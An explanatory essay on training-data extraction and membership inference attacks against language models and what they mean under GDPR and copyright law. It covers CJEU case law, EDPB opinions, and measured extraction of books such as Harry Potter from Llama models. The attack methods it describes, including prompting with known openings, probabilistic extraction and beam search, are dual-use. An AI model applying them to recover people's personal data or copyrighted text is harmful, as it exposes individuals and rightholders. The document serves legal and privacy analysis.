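# Extraction attacks as legal evidence about what model weights contain

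## What does it mean to say that a model contains its training data?

A large language model is the part of a chatbot such as ChatGPT that produces the text. Developers create one by training it on an enormous collection of existing writing, which usually includes books, news articles and web pages. Some of that writing is copyrighted, and some is about identifiable people. Researchers have repeatedly extracted passages of it from finished models, which has raised the question of whether a model still contains the text in a sense that matters to the law.

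The evidence in such disputes comes mostly from two kinds of test. An extraction test is an attempt to make the model produce text from its training data. A membership inference test checks the model's behaviour for signs that a particular text was in the training data, without recovering the text. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because much of the work comes from computer security and privacy research.

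### Tokens, weights and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often smaller than a word, each with its own number. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, uses the example of the name "Mia Müller", which one common scheme splits into four tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".

A model is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which puts the number of parameters in a modern network in the billions, gives the example of the function 2x + 5, where 2 and 5 are the parameters. Changing them to 4 and 7 gives a different result for the same x. The weights start as random numbers. At each position in a passage, the training process calculates how probable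 the network makes every possible next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

The Copyright Office uses as an example a Jane Austen sentence that opens "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Other texts continue the phrase differently ("There are few sights sadder than a ruined book"), and training on each moves the same weights a little towards its own continuation. After a very large number of such adjustments, most sentences have left no trace that anyone could identify as theirs and have only contributed to general regularities of grammar, style and fact.

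A user gives the finished model a prompt, which is some opening text. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure picks one. The procedure can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or choose randomly according to the probabilities (sampling). The software adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the calculation. After "Twinkle twinkle", the most likely continuation is "little star". With sampling, the same prompt can produce different text.

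The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it, so most text is too improbable to recover. If each correct next token in a fifty-token passage (somewhat under forty words) has a probability of one half, the model will produce the passage roughly once in a quadrillion attempts. If each has a probability of 99 per cent, the model will produce it about 60 per cent of the time. A passage becomes easy to recover only when training has made nearly every token in it close to certain.

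Drawing on earlier research, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) report in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that models reproduce a training passage more often when it occurs many times in the training data and when the model is large, and that longer prompts extract more text. They cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word. The same weights hold both the recoverable text and the general patterns, and a pattern held in enough detail is the text itself.

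### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a text when someone could recover that specific text from it, and not only general patterns to which the text contributed. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a grainy but unmistakable copy of a training photograph whose caption included that name. Asked for Darth Vader in a bike accident in Telford, ChatGPT's image generator produced a recognisable Vader in a scene that no training image showed. Only the Lotz picture is a case of memorisation by this definition, although the Vader picture may raise copyright questions of its own. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026)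 adds that the model must give the text a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data, because a capable model can also complete a predictable sentence that was never in its training set.

In extraction, a person recovers training data by querying a model or using its weights. A well-known example comes from the copyright complaint that the New York Times filed against Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. When prompted with the opening of a Times article on the taxi trade, OpenAI's GPT-4 produced a long stretch of the article with scattered differences, such as "its yellow cabs" for "its signature yellow cabs". Cooper and Grimmelmann use "extraction" only for deliberate attempts and "regurgitation" for any such output, whether or not the user wanted it. A failed extraction attempt proves little, since a longer prompt or more tries might have succeeded.

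Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given record was in its training data. A typical clue is that the model assigns the record a higher probability than similar records from outside the training set. The test does not extract any text from the model. The Hamburg commissioner likewise notes that these tests bear on how likely it is that a developer used certain data, and leave open whether the model stores it.

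Suppose a local newspaper once printed a letter from Mia Müller about her landlord, and the letter went into a model's training data. If a tester types in the first sentence and the model returns the rest, the tester has extracted the letter, which is good evidence that the model memorised it. Another tester finds only that the model assigns the letter a noticeably higher probability than it assigns to letters the paper printed after training ended. That tester can conclude that the letter was probably in the training data, even if nobody ever gets the model to output a line of it.

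### Three claims that people run together

"The model contains the letter" can mean any of three things.

- **Use:** the developer used the text in training.
- **Retrieval:** someone can get the text back out of the model.
- **Storage:** the law should treat the text as stored in the weights.

A book can be used to train a model without being retrievable from it. Meta trained its Llama models on a dataset that included the book *Killer Instinct*. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to every stretch of fifty tokens in the book, and compared the results with those for a later book by the same author that could not have been in the training data. Only one stretch of *Killer Instinct* scored above the threshold set using the later book. As far as this test can detect, the model had memorised practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

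Training data can be retrievable from a model without the model storing it in any sense that would matter to a court. For example, researchers have got ChatGPT to output an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which certainly appears many times in its training data. Nobody owns a copyright in such a list and it concerns no individual, so whether the weights contain it doesn't matter under copyright or data protection law.

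The question is harder when the text has legal protection. The parties may then agree on the experiments and still dispute whether the model stores the text, because that depends on what the law means by a copy or by personal data. Retrieval is also a matter of degree. By the same method, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 queries. Some of the rest was so improbable that producing it at a thousand queries a second would take several times the age of the universe. The measurement does not determine whether such text is "in" the model for legal purposes.

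Inferring use from retrieval is safer than the reverse. If a tester has ruled out predictable text and chance, retrieving a passage shows that the model was trained on it in some form, because a model cannot memorise text that was wholly absent from its training data. That form may be a near-duplicate, such as someone else's quotation of the passage, so the developer may never have had the book.

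### What depends on the answer

In the European Union, whether a model stores its training data decides how far data protection law reaches. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. A library card number can be personal data for anyone with access to the library's records, because those records link the number to a person. Encoded information can also be personal data, so a photograph of someone remains personal data when a computer saves it as a file that no human can read directly. Information is anonymous, and falls outside the GDPR, when nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

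If a model's weights hold personal data, people can exercise their rights of access, rectification and erasure against the model itself. Storing, downloading or sharing the model would then count as processing personal data, which requires a legal basis. If the weights hold none, those rights apply only to the service's inputs and outputs. The Hamburg commissioner's view is that language models store no personal data, while Nolte and colleagues hold that a model is itself personal data whenever someone can retrieve personal data from it. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) calls for case-by-case assessment.

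The question matters in practice because erasing one fact from a model's weights is hard. Nolte and colleagues used an editing tool to change a small open model's answer about the US president's last name. The edited model output the new name for the test prompt but still output the old one for a related prompt.

In copyright law, whether a model contains its training data decides whether holding or distributing the model is itself copying. Making a copy in any form is reproduction, which needs the rightholder's permission or a legal exception. The US Copyright Act describes copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Cooper and Grimmelmann read this as a test of function. A drive that holds a film is a copy of the film, even at a lower resolution and in another file format, because someone can get the film back from it. On that reading,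 a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) argues that a model is not necessarily a copy of a text just because the text can be extracted from it. The paper gives the example of an encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds. The PDF has all the information of the readable file, yet arguably it is not a copy, because nobody can open it. Standard software opens an ordinary PDF, whereas an extraction attack is unreliable and often requires the attacker to already have part of the text. The paper compares such an attack to reconstructing a deleted file from a hard drive. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether prompting a model is more like opening a file or recovering a deleted one. The comparison with a deleted file looks weak when a short, natural prompt produces a long passage, and much stronger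 when the attacker has to supply most of the context.

A finding that a model is a copy would not settle whether anyone has infringed copyright, since the copy may fall under a licence or an exception such as fair use in the United States. But it would extend the dispute beyond training. In a 2025 case against the AI company Anthropic, a US court held that copying books to train a model was fair use, but whether the finished model is another copy is a separate question. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI and has co-written research with Cooper and Swanberg, told *The Atlantic* (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he was unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request. If judges decide that it contains one, plaintiffs could ask for the model to be destroyed as an infringing copy.

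### The model and the product around it

Most people use a model only as part of a product. A chatbot also has a user interface and usually has filters that block certain requests or check the answer before the user sees it. According to the Hamburg commissioner, the software may also add material from a database or a web search to the user's prompt before the model processes it.

A chatbot's output can therefore make its model appear to contain more or less of a text than it does. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article, the text may have come from the weights, or the software may have fetched the article from the web and placed it in the prompt. In the second case the output may still infringe copyright or disclose personal data, but it shows nothing about what training left in the model. A chatbot that refuses to continue a novel may be running a filter over a model that has memorised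 the whole book. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, where Google keeps complete scans in its database but permanently withholds some pages and snippets from searchers.

Researchers can avoid the problem when the developer publishes the weights, as Meta does with Llama, because they can run the model on its own and calculate the exact probability of any passage. With a closed model, outsiders generally have access only through the product or a paid API, and the company decides what surrounds the model in each. Anyone attributing a passage to a closed model's weights needs to establish at least that web search was off and that the passage was not already in the prompt.

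## Why do data protection regulators ask how likely extraction is?

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles, whether information is personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could identify a person from it. The recital refers to all the means that the controller (the person or body that decides why and how to process the data) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and it lists cost, time and available technology as factors. A remote chance of extracting Mia Müller's letter from a model's weights is therefore not enough to make the model personal data. Regulators use extraction research to judge how remote that chance is.

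### The Court of Justice on identifying people

In several cases unrelated to AI, the Court of Justice of the European Union worked out how to apply this test.

In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), a website operator kept its visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that route data to a device. Only the visitors' internet providers knew which subscriber had which address, but the Court still treated the addresses as personal data when the operator held them. As the commentary *ECJ paves the way for analysis and evaluation of pseudonymised data* explains, the operator could report a cyberattack to the competent authority, which could then get the subscriber's details from the provider. The Court added that a method of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

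*OC v Commission* (C-479/22 P, March 2024) concerned a press release about a person it did not name. The Court noted that press releases go to journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than most people. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the assessment of whether the person could be identified therefore had to cover what those journalists could find out. The EDPB keeps national data protection authorities consistent with one another.

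The most recent case, *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), was decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with random codes that only the SRB could match to people. Several of those affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, that the SRB had not told them their comments would go to Deloitte.

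According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Court held that a person's opinions are necessarily closely linked to that person, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. It also held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not personal data in every case and for every holder. If the safeguards prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who the commenters were.

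*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) interprets the judgment as implicitly rejecting the "absolutist" position, under which data is personal for everybody as soon as one party can identify the person. But even under the relative approach, data does not stay anonymous if the recipient makes it available to someone else who is reasonably likely to be able to identify the people in it.

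Access to a language model also varies. Its developer has the weights and the training data, a company that downloads the model has only the weights, and a member of the public using a chatbot has neither. After *SRB*, the same model could in principle be personal data for the developer and anonymous for somebody else. Unlike the Deloitte comments, which lacked names, a memorised letter may include its writer's name, so the obstacle is extracting the letter.

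### Hamburg's case that models hold no personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection published a discussion paper with a two-stage argument. If the first stage is right, the likelihood of extraction is irrelevant.

The commissioner argues that neither tokens nor the learned relationships between them relate to anybody. The name "Mia Müller" is nowhere in the weights. Training might, for example, leave a tendency for "ller" to follow "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make *Mühe*, the German for "effort". That tendency reflects the German language and carries no information about a woman called Mia Müller. The commissioner contrasts this with what the Court had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or something belonging to one.

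The commissioner also rejects a comparison between weights and encrypted text, because no key restores a model's training data the way a decryption key restores the full text.

The second stage deals with the awkward fact that researchers had got models to reproduce training data, including information about people. The commissioner gives several reasons to doubt that this changes the legal position:

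- A model can produce text that matches its training data by coincidence.
- Reproduction typically takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise and time that the average user lacks.
- An attacker who wants to know whether the output is genuine or invented has to compare it with the training data, which developers rarely publish in full.
- Breaking through a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany, and under *Breyer* unlawful or disproportionate means do not count.

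One research team had put the cost of its attack at 200 dollars. The commissioner replies that this covered 25 million queries but not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of partial training data.

It follows that a company can store a model on its own server without raising a data protection issue. Unlawful training is then the developer's responsibility and does not affect the company's use of the model. The commissioner still advises companies to install filters against extraction, but doubts that anything an attacker extracted would be personal data.

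Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar view in October 2023, as the Hamburg paper notes. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is produced by processing personal data but contains only aggregated figures and conclusions.

### Replies to Hamburg and Denmark

The argument from tokens is weak because the letters of the alphabet do not relate to anybody either, yet a typed letter from Mia Müller is personal data. The question is whether the fragments together yield information about her. Nolte and colleagues make the related point that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. The commissioner's description fits most training text, which leaves only general patterns in the weights, but not a passage stored in enough detail for someone to recover it. If that passage is a letter of complaint, *SRB* suggests that it relates to its writer.

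Nolte and colleagues object to the Danish comparison of models to statistical reports because nobody can type a person's name into a statistical report and get information about that person back. But statistical reports can also reveal information about individuals. The EDPB guidelines describe a company that publishes the total pay of its engineers, 550,000 euros. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers make up a team costing 480,000 euros. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns 70,000 euros. So even if a model is a kind of statistical summary, someone still has to check what a determined reader could extract from it.

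Nolte and colleagues add that data need not be accurate to be personal, which answers the objection that models only generate new and sometimes wrong text. They are right, but their point does not help anyone distinguish distorted memorized information about a real person from invented information.

Their experiment with the US president's surname is weaker evidence of stored personal data than they suggest. They chose a president to avoid exposing anyone less well known, and argue that the same reasoning applies to any person. But models memorise what their training data repeats, and few names appear more often than a president's. The experiment is therefore little evidence that a model stores data about somebody who once wrote to a local newspaper. They also suggest treating personal data inside a model as a form of pseudonymised data. Since *SRB*, that would no longer settle whether the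 model contains personal data, because pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it.

The commissioner's paper measures effort by what an average user can do. It cites *Breyer* but not *OC*, where the Court considered the most skilled readers the press release was likely to reach. When a developer publishes a model's weights, security researchers are among the people who download them.

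Attackers also have less need for the original training data than scientists do. A scientist needs something to compare an output with to prove that it came from training, but someone who gets an address from a model and wants to misuse it can check whether the person lives there. The commissioner's point still applies where no such check exists, because an attacker who cannot tell real details from invented ones has not learned much about anyone.

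### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

National authorities had no common position on this when the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024. One question was whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the EDPB answered that it does not always do so. National authorities must take "utmost account" of the Opinion when they investigate, so it carries more weight than Hamburg's discussion paper, published five months earlier. The debate continued in Germany, where the federal data protection commissioner held a consultation on memorised data in 2025.

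Some models fail the anonymity test straight away because they are about particular people by design. Examples are a model trained on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice and a model built to answer questions about named individuals from its training data.

The harder cases are models that nobody designed to give out personal data. Here the EDPB's starting point is that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original but from which someone may still be able to obtain it. To count as anonymous, such a model has to meet two conditions, both judged by the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

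- The likelihood of directly extracting personal data about people in the training data is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

The EDPB uses "extraction" more narrowly than most researchers do, to cover in particular working the data out from the model itself, with little or no use of the query interface. The second condition covers ordinary prompting, including when a user comes across somebody's phone number without looking for it. A developer who has blocked every risky prompt could meet the second condition and still fail the first, because filters don't stop someone who has the weights. The EDPB says the evaluation should take direct access to the model into account.

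The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, and the EDPB puts no number on it. The EDPB is not entirely consistent about how strict the test is. In one paragraph of the Opinion it asks for evidence that personal data "cannot be extracted" with reasonable means, but in the conclusion it asks only that the likelihood of extraction be insignificant. The conclusion fits the case law better, since the Court has never required the risk to be zero.

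The test also has a stricter requirement, that the likelihood be insignificant for every person in the training data. Suppose the training data mentions fifty million people, and an attacker has a realistic prospect of recovering information about one in a million of them. That is only 0.0001 per cent, but it amounts to fifty people, so the model is not anonymous. Average extraction rates are therefore a poor guide to legal status. Developers need to know about the worst cases, which are often people whose details appear many times in the training data.

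Most of the factors that the EDPB lists for judging which means are reasonably likely come from Recital 26:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual the records are;
- the context in which the developer releases or uses the model, including limits on access;
- any additional information that would allow identification;
- the cost and time needed to obtain that information;
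- the technology available at the time, and how it is developing.

The likelihood of extraction can depend on who has access to the model. An unknown number of people can attack a public model using an unknown range of methods, while only employees can reach an internal one. The EDPB therefore accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing and resistance in the two cases, but controllers in both must be able to justify their conclusions.

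The EDPB also tells authorities to apply the latest European guidance on anonymisation, which in 2024 was an opinion from 2014. Under that guidance, data may count as anonymous if nobody can single out a person in it, link it to other records about the same person, or infer information about a person from it. Data that fails any of these three criteria needs a thorough evaluation of the risk. The EDPB expects most models to need this evaluation, and some of them could still turn out to be anonymous. Nolte and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they read the EDPB's opinion as making a model pass all three criteria, which they call a very high bar.

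### Who has to prove it

The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply with it, a duty known as accountability. A company that claims its model is anonymous therefore has to support the claim. The Hamburg paper largely discusses whether an outsider could prove that a model stores personal data. Under the Opinion, the authority starts from the developer's evidence and does not have to extract anything itself.

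The EDPB lists factors that authorities should look for, none of them compulsory or decisive. Many concern the developer's decisions before or during training, such as whether it left out unsuitable sources, filtered out personal data it did not need, and took steps against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. The EDPB considers it crucial whether the developer used effective privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can change the model.

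The EDPB's examples include tests for regurgitation, reconstruction of training data and membership inference. It cautions that passing a test against a known attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. France's regulator has since published its own guidance on testing.

The documentation should ideally cover the following:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one;
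- advice from the company's data protection officer;
- the measures taken for each source of training data, with web addresses;
- the attackers whom the developer had in mind;
- the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters;
- who tested the model, when, how and with what results;
- what the developer told the companies that deploy the model.

The EDPB includes membership inference among the attacks that a developer should test against. In a footnote to the same Opinion, it cites a paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) whose title states that such attacks "cannot prove" that a model was trained on someone's data. The EDPB does not comment on the tension, but the two can be reconciled because a developer knows what it trained on. It can check the test's guesses against that record and measure how much the model reveals, while an outsider who runs the same test has no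 such record.

The EDPB and Hamburg also disagree about why membership in the training data matters. Hamburg holds that it shows nothing about storage, while the EDPB counts it among the things someone may be able to infer from a model. In an example of the harm from the 2026 guidelines, a dataset comes from the members of a rowing club, so showing that it includes Alex's record reveals that Alex belongs to the club. Training data membership could reveal a person's medical history if the model was trained on one hospital's patient files, but it usually reveals very little if the model was trained on a large part of the public web.

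If an authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the developer breached its accountability duty. It should then also check compliance with the rest of the GDPR. A breach finding on this ground shows only that the developer failed to support its claim of anonymity. It is not evidence that anyone could retrieve a particular person's data, nor could a copyright claimant use it to show that the weights contain a given text.

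Whether a model counts as anonymous matters most to a developer that trained it unlawfully. If the model retains personal data and another company deploys it, the EDPB expects authorities to consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer trained it. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Under the Hamburg view, the developer's breach never affects the company deploying the model, but under the EDPB's view, whether it does may depend on the quality of someone else's extraction tests.

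### The 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines to update the 2014 opinion. The consultation closed on 30 October, and the final version may differ. The guidelines cover all kinds of data and mention AI models only a few times, but they are likely to shape how authorities assess models because the Opinion directs authorities to the latest guidance.

The guidelines incorporate *SRB*. The same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another, so the EDPB offers two approaches. Under the contextual approach, an organisation identifies everyone who might get hold of the data and works out what each could do with it. This follows the legal standard exactly but is laborious, and an organisation that overlooks one capable attacker may wrongly conclude that its data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the organisation ignores differences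 between holders and considers whether anyone could identify a person. If nobody could, the data is safely anonymous. Otherwise, the organisation can treat the data as personal or go on to the contextual approach.

The simplified approach is a voluntary precaution that can go further than the law requires. The EDPB says in a footnote that third parties cannot use it to prove definitively that data is personal. A research team with the full weights, a large budget and a copy of the training data may well recover someone's details, and a developer relying on the simplified approach would then have to stop calling the model anonymous. But to show that the model is personal data in the hands of a particular company, the team would also need to show that the company, or somebody to whom it might pass the model, is reasonably likely to have comparable means.

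On several points the draft undercuts Hamburg's argument about effort:

- **Expertise.** An organisation that lacks the skill to identify people could hire someone who has it, and that counts as a means reasonably likely to be used.
- **Motive.** The EDPB warns against relying on the idea that nobody would bother, because motives are hard to establish and change over time. Hamburg had observed that only researchers currently went to the trouble of attacking models.
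- **Legality.** Organisations can generally assume that people obey the law. Evidence of a concrete risk can rebut the assumption, for example if nobody enforces the prohibition or people have already broken it in similar situations. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so a chatbot's terms of use would not be enough.
- **Cost.** Most documented techniques need only limited resources, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make them cheaper still.

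Under the guidelines, anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the EDPB recommends periodic reassessment. This is a particular difficulty for published weights because a developer can change an online service in response to a new attack, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

One part of the draft could help developers. The EDPB groups AI models with other aggregated data, from which people can sometimes draw conclusions about individuals, and limits which conclusions count. A conclusion must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and rely on the data being tested. It must also be one that general knowledge or information about the whole population could not have supplied. For example, someone might guess from "green is a popular colour"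 that Connor likes green, but the guess does not make the statement data about Connor.

We can test whether a conclusion about John Smith relies on his records by comparing what a process *A* produces from the original data *D* with what it produces from *D′*, the same data without his records. If the conclusion can be drawn equally well from *A(D)* and *A(D′)*, it does not come from his records. For a language model, *A* would be training, and the comparison would separate a model that has memorised his medical history from one that can make a good guess at it from his age and occupation. Differential privacy limits the difference between *A(D)* and *A(D′)* in advance, for every person in the data.

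Retraining a large model without one person's records is rarely practical. Nolte and colleagues estimate that the energy alone for one training run can cost several million dollars. The guidelines also let an organisation trace how someone reached the conclusion, but this is difficult with a neural network. Where neither tracing nor comparison with a retrained model is possible, the organisation can show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge, which creates a presumption in its favour. On this approach, the president's surname would probably not count against a model, but a private person's home address recovered from the weights would be much harder to attribute to general knowledge.

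The draft also requires a technique's results to be reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat that person differently, though they need not be perfectly accurate. In one example, somebody tries to work out every employee's salary from a company dataset and can be confident of getting only one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not regard that technique as effective. This partly supports Hamburg's point about verification, since an attacker may likewise be unable to tell which numbers are real when a model mixes a few real phone numbers with thousands of invented ones. That argument would not help the developer if the attacker could check the numbers by ringing them, or if the model gave noticeably higher probabilities to the real ones.

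Finally, the draft confirms that data about one identifiable person is enough for the GDPR to apply. If a dataset mixes anonymous and personal data and the holder does not treat the parts separately, all of it falls under the GDPR. A company can remove a few risky rows from a table, but a model's weights work together, so a few recoverable records could bring the entire model under the regulation.

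### The proposal to change the definition

Legislation could change the definition of personal data that regulators start from. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have changed the definition so that data would not necessarily be personal even if it could be used to identify someone. Chiara describes this as an effort to write recent case law, particularly *SRB*, into the legislation. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the amendment in a joint opinion, and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

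The member states sided with the regulators. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The position also includes provisions on the legal grounds for using personal data to train AI, which could make training easier to justify without changing what counts as personal data in the finished model.

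Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its position, and it had not done so when the Council announced its agreement. On 17 November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, the existing definition applies, along with the test of means reasonably likely to be used.

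## How is extraction measured, and how much has been extracted?

Under the EDPB's Opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. In copyright disputes, a lot depends on how much of a book a model can reproduce and how easily. The earliest research showed only that extraction was possible, while later methods estimate the probability of extracting a particular passage.

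### The first extraction from GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They had it generate 600,000 passages with little or no prompting, then used statistical scores to select the 1,800 that looked most like memorised text. They confirmed that 604 of these were memorised by searching the web and checking the training data with OpenAI's help. Some of the 604 contained the names and contact details of private individuals.

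The study showed that extraction was possible, but not how much GPT-2 had memorised. The 604 passages came from a small sample of what the model could produce, and the researchers examined only the most promising part of it.

### Discoverable extraction

In discoverable extraction, a tester gives the model the start of a text known to be in its training data and checks whether the model produces the rest. The usual version takes 100 tokens from the text, uses the first 50 as the prompt and requires the model to output the other 50 exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, note that developers routinely include average rates from such tests in their technical reports on new models.

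Most testers use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and record each passage as either extracted or not. This can miss text that a user could easily obtain. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. After a 50-token prompt, the correct token was the model's first choice 36 times in a row, but the 37th correct token was its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore picked a wrong token, the rest of the output diverged from the original, and the extraction failed by the standard test. When the software instead sampled from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step, as many products do in some form, the whole passage had a 16.2 per cent chance of being generated. A user would need about six attempts on average.

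### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring the probability, *p*, that a model prompted with the start of a passage will produce the rest in a single attempt. The tester runs the full passage through the model once and multiplies together the probabilities of each correct token after the prompt. The tester does not have to generate any text, but does need the model's token probabilities.

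The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The table shows this average for a 50-token passage in which every correct token has the same probability.

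| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage (*p*) | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 194 | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.09% | about 1,060 | about 3,170 |
| 0.50 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | over a quadrillion | over 3 quadrillion |

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will produce a full 50-token passage only about once in 194 attempts, even though it seems to have memorised the passage well. After 194 attempts, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the passage has not appeared. At the same probability per token, a 100-token passage has only a 0.0027 per cent chance of appearing in a given attempt, so producing it would take more than 37,000 attempts on average.

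Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not say how many attempts are too many. A developer might accept that users can easily extract a stock phrase, but not that they can extract a phone number even after a thousand tries.

The formula also describes only one way of attacking a model, which is to repeat the same prompt. Someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) adapts this technique to find copies with small differences. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimate that a technique of this kind can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples. A passage may therefore be practical to extract even if it would take thousands of ordinary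 attempts.

### Books in open-weight models

An average extraction rate is of little use to an author who wants to know about one book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction separately for each of 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used for training. The researchers chose half at random. The other half included books by authors who were suing Meta, along with other popular and obscure titles.

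The researchers divided each book into overlapping 100-token stretches, starting a new one about every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 stretches. They counted the second half of a stretch as extracted if the model, given the first half, had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it word for word. "Coverage" is the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted passage.

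Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the highest coverage, appeared to have memorised about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 per cent. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 per cent, and it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The next table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each column counts only passages that the model would produce with at least the stated probability.

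| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

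The developers of all three models had trained them on Books3, so each had presumably seen both books.

Coverage measures memorisation in 50-token pieces, each prompted with the 50 tokens before it. It does not show that the model could recite the whole book on request. Anyone using this method to obtain a book would already need much of its text.

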